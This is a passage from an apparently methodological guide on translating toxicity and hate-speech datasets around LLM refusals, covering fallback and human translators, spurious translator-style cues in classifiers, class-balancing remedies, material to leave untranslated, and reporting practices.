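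This is simple and recovers nearly everything, but the translations may be worse. Paul and colleagues also translated their training data with each system and applied the same strict quality filter to both versions. The filter kept 100,000 of Llama's translations and 90,000 of Google's. The difference is fairly small, and the model that scored the translations was based on Llama, so it may have given higher scores to Llama's style.

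Other comparisons are less favourable to conventional systems. *Translate, then Detect* lists the translator that led to the best toxicity detection in each of the 17 languages. GPT-4o was best in nine, the original Llama in six and the fine-tuned Llama in two. NLLB wasn't best in any, even though it doesn't refuse. On the social media posts that Nishimwe and colleagues used, NLLB scored below both Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on three of four datasets, despite Llama's refusals.

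For hateful posts, it also matters whether the translation stays hateful. Alastruey and colleagues compared their own systems with NLLB and Gemma 3 27B and concluded that all of them reliably preserved how toxic a text was. But their test flagged only translations that were more toxic than the source, so it would have missed any that were less toxic.

A translation can also be correct but unnatural. In *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)*, Schoene, Ortega and colleagues (2024) used a conventional system to translate 50 phrases related to suicide into 200 languages. For example, "my suicide letter" became "Mein Selbstmordbrief" in German, which is grammatical, but Germans would normally write "Mein Abschiedsbrief" (my farewell letter). A classifier trained on the first phrase might miss the second. If even GPT-4 misreads the slang in Korean posts about suicide, a conventional system will probably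 do worse.

Output from the second system needs the same checks as output from the first. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that weak models sometimes got stuck repeating words in low-resource languages, which affected more than 27% of one provider's Yoruba output.

### Human translators

A person can translate a post that a model refuses, and usually knows how people really swear or talk about suicide. Schoene and colleagues want local speakers to correct a machine's output and also add expressions that a translation would never produce, such as the Danish phrase for dying that literally means putting down one's wooden clogs.

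The 138 posts in the invented dataset are short, so a translator might need only a day or two. Six languages would require 828 translations and six translators to pay. The translators would finish sooner if they corrected a conventional translation system's output, but such translations can keep traces of the machine's style.

The work can also be distressing. Most of the refused posts are hateful, and they may include the worst in the dataset. A translator who receives only these posts has a much harder job than someone who translates the whole dataset.

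Some researchers take precautions to protect the people who read harmful text. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Google Translate to translate harmful questions, and a person proofread only 100 randomly chosen translations for each language. The researchers warned their annotators about the content beforehand. The Swiss researchers showed their material only to court staff who routinely handle such cases. Translators should also be free to skip a post, and researchers can mix in harmless posts and spread the work over several days.

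### How a second translator can mislead a classifier

If a second translator handles only the 138 refused posts, 72% of its translations are hateful, compared with 4% of the first translator's. The second translator's style then becomes a clue to the label. Test posts from the same dataset contain the same clue, so the test score will be too high.

Classifiers can learn such differences. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier correctly identified which of five chat systems had written a text 97.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the words were in random order, so much of the difference was in word choice. Translators have less freedom than a system answering a question, so their styles should be harder to tell apart. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) notes that methods for identifying models don't always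 transfer between languages, but this offers little protection here because the classifier trains and runs in the same language.

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, trained classifiers to distinguish human translations from those of four machine systems. The classifiers did well on systems included in their training data but caught far fewer translations from new ones. A classifier trained on a mixed dataset has an easier task, because the dataset includes translations from both translators.

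The same study found that detection was more reliable on longer passages than on single sentences, so the clue should be weaker in short forum posts. The clue may also be hard to notice by reading. When given no examples, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recognised 30% or less of the machine translations into English. A researcher who skims the dataset, or asks an LLM to inspect it, could easily conclude that the two translators sound alike.

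*HaloGuard 1.0* describes an extreme version of this problem in a safety filter. In an early design, only the harmful prompts were translated, and the harmless ones stayed in English. The filter learned to treat any text in a non-Latin script as suspicious, and it rated the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Two translators into the same language differ much less than two scripts do, but a filter can learn to associate one translator's style with harm in the same way.

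Sorting the posts before translation, as Paul and colleagues did, can make translation style an even stronger clue to whether a post is hateful. Suppose a safety classifier sends 95% of the hateful posts and 2% of the others to the second system. That system translates 475 hateful posts and 190 others, while the first translates 25 hateful posts and 9,310 others. The odds that a post is hateful are about 930 times as high among the second system's translations as among the first's. If only the refused posts go to the second system, the ratio is 62. Paul and colleagues don't report whether their Hindi model learned to associate Google's style with harmful requests.

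### How to avoid the false clue

The surest remedy is to translate everything with one system. For *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset in African languages, Google Translate translated all the text, safe and unsafe, and annotators then reviewed the translations. The drawback is that every post gets a translation of the conventional system's quality, including the 98.6% that the LLM would have translated.

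Translating everything with one system solves the problem only if that system doesn't refuse. In its final design, *HaloGuard 1.0* used one LLM for each group of languages to translate both the harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts. It then dropped the refusals, which were typically 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language. The 20% in the invented dataset is therefore plausible for some 2026 models, at least when the texts are requests for harmful help rather than hateful posts.

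The other remedy is to send a random sample of accepted posts, say 1,000, through both systems. The researcher trains the classifier on the mixed dataset without these posts, then runs it on both translations of each post. If it flags more of the second system's versions as hateful, either the classifier has learned to associate that system's style with hate or the second system makes posts sound harsher.

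Adding the second system's versions to the training data also weakens the clue, but a random sample has to be large:

| Accepted posts also translated by the second system | Total translated by the second system | Hateful share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 72% |
| 1,000 at random | 1,138 | 12% |
| 5,000 at random | 5,138 | 6% |
| 1,862 non-hateful posts | 2,000 | 5% |

The last row needs fewer translations because it adds only non-hateful posts. If the second system's versions of these 1,862 posts replace the first system's, exactly 5% of the posts each system has translated are hateful, so knowing which system translated a post doesn't help predict its label. In general, the second system should translate the same fraction of each class, which here is a fifth.

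Even with balanced labels, the second system still translates the more explicit hateful posts, so its style could become a clue to explicitness. Having it also translate some hateful posts that the first system accepted would reduce this. If the dataset contains two versions of the same post, both have to go into the training set or both into the test set. Otherwise, the classifier is tested on posts it has already seen in slightly different words.

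If the second translator is a person, the same mixture would also make the work less distressing, but translating 2,000 posts is more than 14 times as much work as translating 138. A researcher who can't afford this could have the person translate a smaller sample of accepted posts. The researcher could then use that sample to check for the false clue and report the result.

### What to leave untranslated

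A conventional system will translate almost anything without a warning, so the researcher should screen the refused posts before passing them on. A refusal is a poor guide to whether a post is lawful, but any unlawful material is most likely to be among the refused posts.

Researchers should leave unlawful sexual material involving minors untranslated. Laws differ on when written text qualifies. A researcher who finds a post that might qualify should ask their institution's legal office how to handle and report it, and shouldn't retry the translation or send the post to another provider or a human translator. The published dataset can state how many posts it omits for this reason without including their text or identifiers.

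Court rulings and survivors' accounts that describe abuse are different, because courts, doctors and researchers have good reasons to read them. These texts still need careful handling. The Swiss benchmark consists of rulings the court had already anonymised and published, but the researchers share it only on request, under an agreement that forbids passing it on. They restrict it because gathering the most severe passages in one place creates a risk that the scattered originals don't.

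Working instructions for serious harm, such as building a weapon, are also better left untranslated. A few harmless posts may not be worth translating either. If a post's label depends on a pun or slur with no Finnish equivalent, the label won't fit the translation, whether a person or a model writes it.

### What to publish

Readers can judge a translated dataset much better if the researcher publishes:

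- the exact model version and the dates of the translation, since providers change models and filters over time;
- the settings, including the temperature, the full prompts, the filter thresholds and the number of retries;
- the number of refusals for each class in each language, both after the first attempt and at the end;
- the identifiers of the missing items, except those withheld for legal reasons;
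- the route used for each item, including the name of the model or system, or a note that a person translated it.

Recording the route takes little effort if the program does it during translation. The developers of *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, keep the provider and the outcome of each processing stage with every translated record. A short table can then summarise the routes. In this example, retries recover 55 posts and a second translator handles most of the rest:

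| Route | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| First translator, first attempt | 400 | 8,395 |
| First translator, retry | 40 | 15 |
| Second translator, after refusals | 57 | 23 |
| Second translator, to balance the classes | 0 | 1,067 |
| Left untranslated | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 |

Hateful posts make up 5% of each translator's output, and the hateful class has lost three posts instead of 100. Because the retries left fewer posts for the second translator, balancing the classes took 1,067 extra translations instead of 1,862.

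The list of missing identifiers can serve as an index to the most extreme posts in the original dataset. If that dataset is public, the researcher can publish the counts and give the list only to people who explain why they need it.
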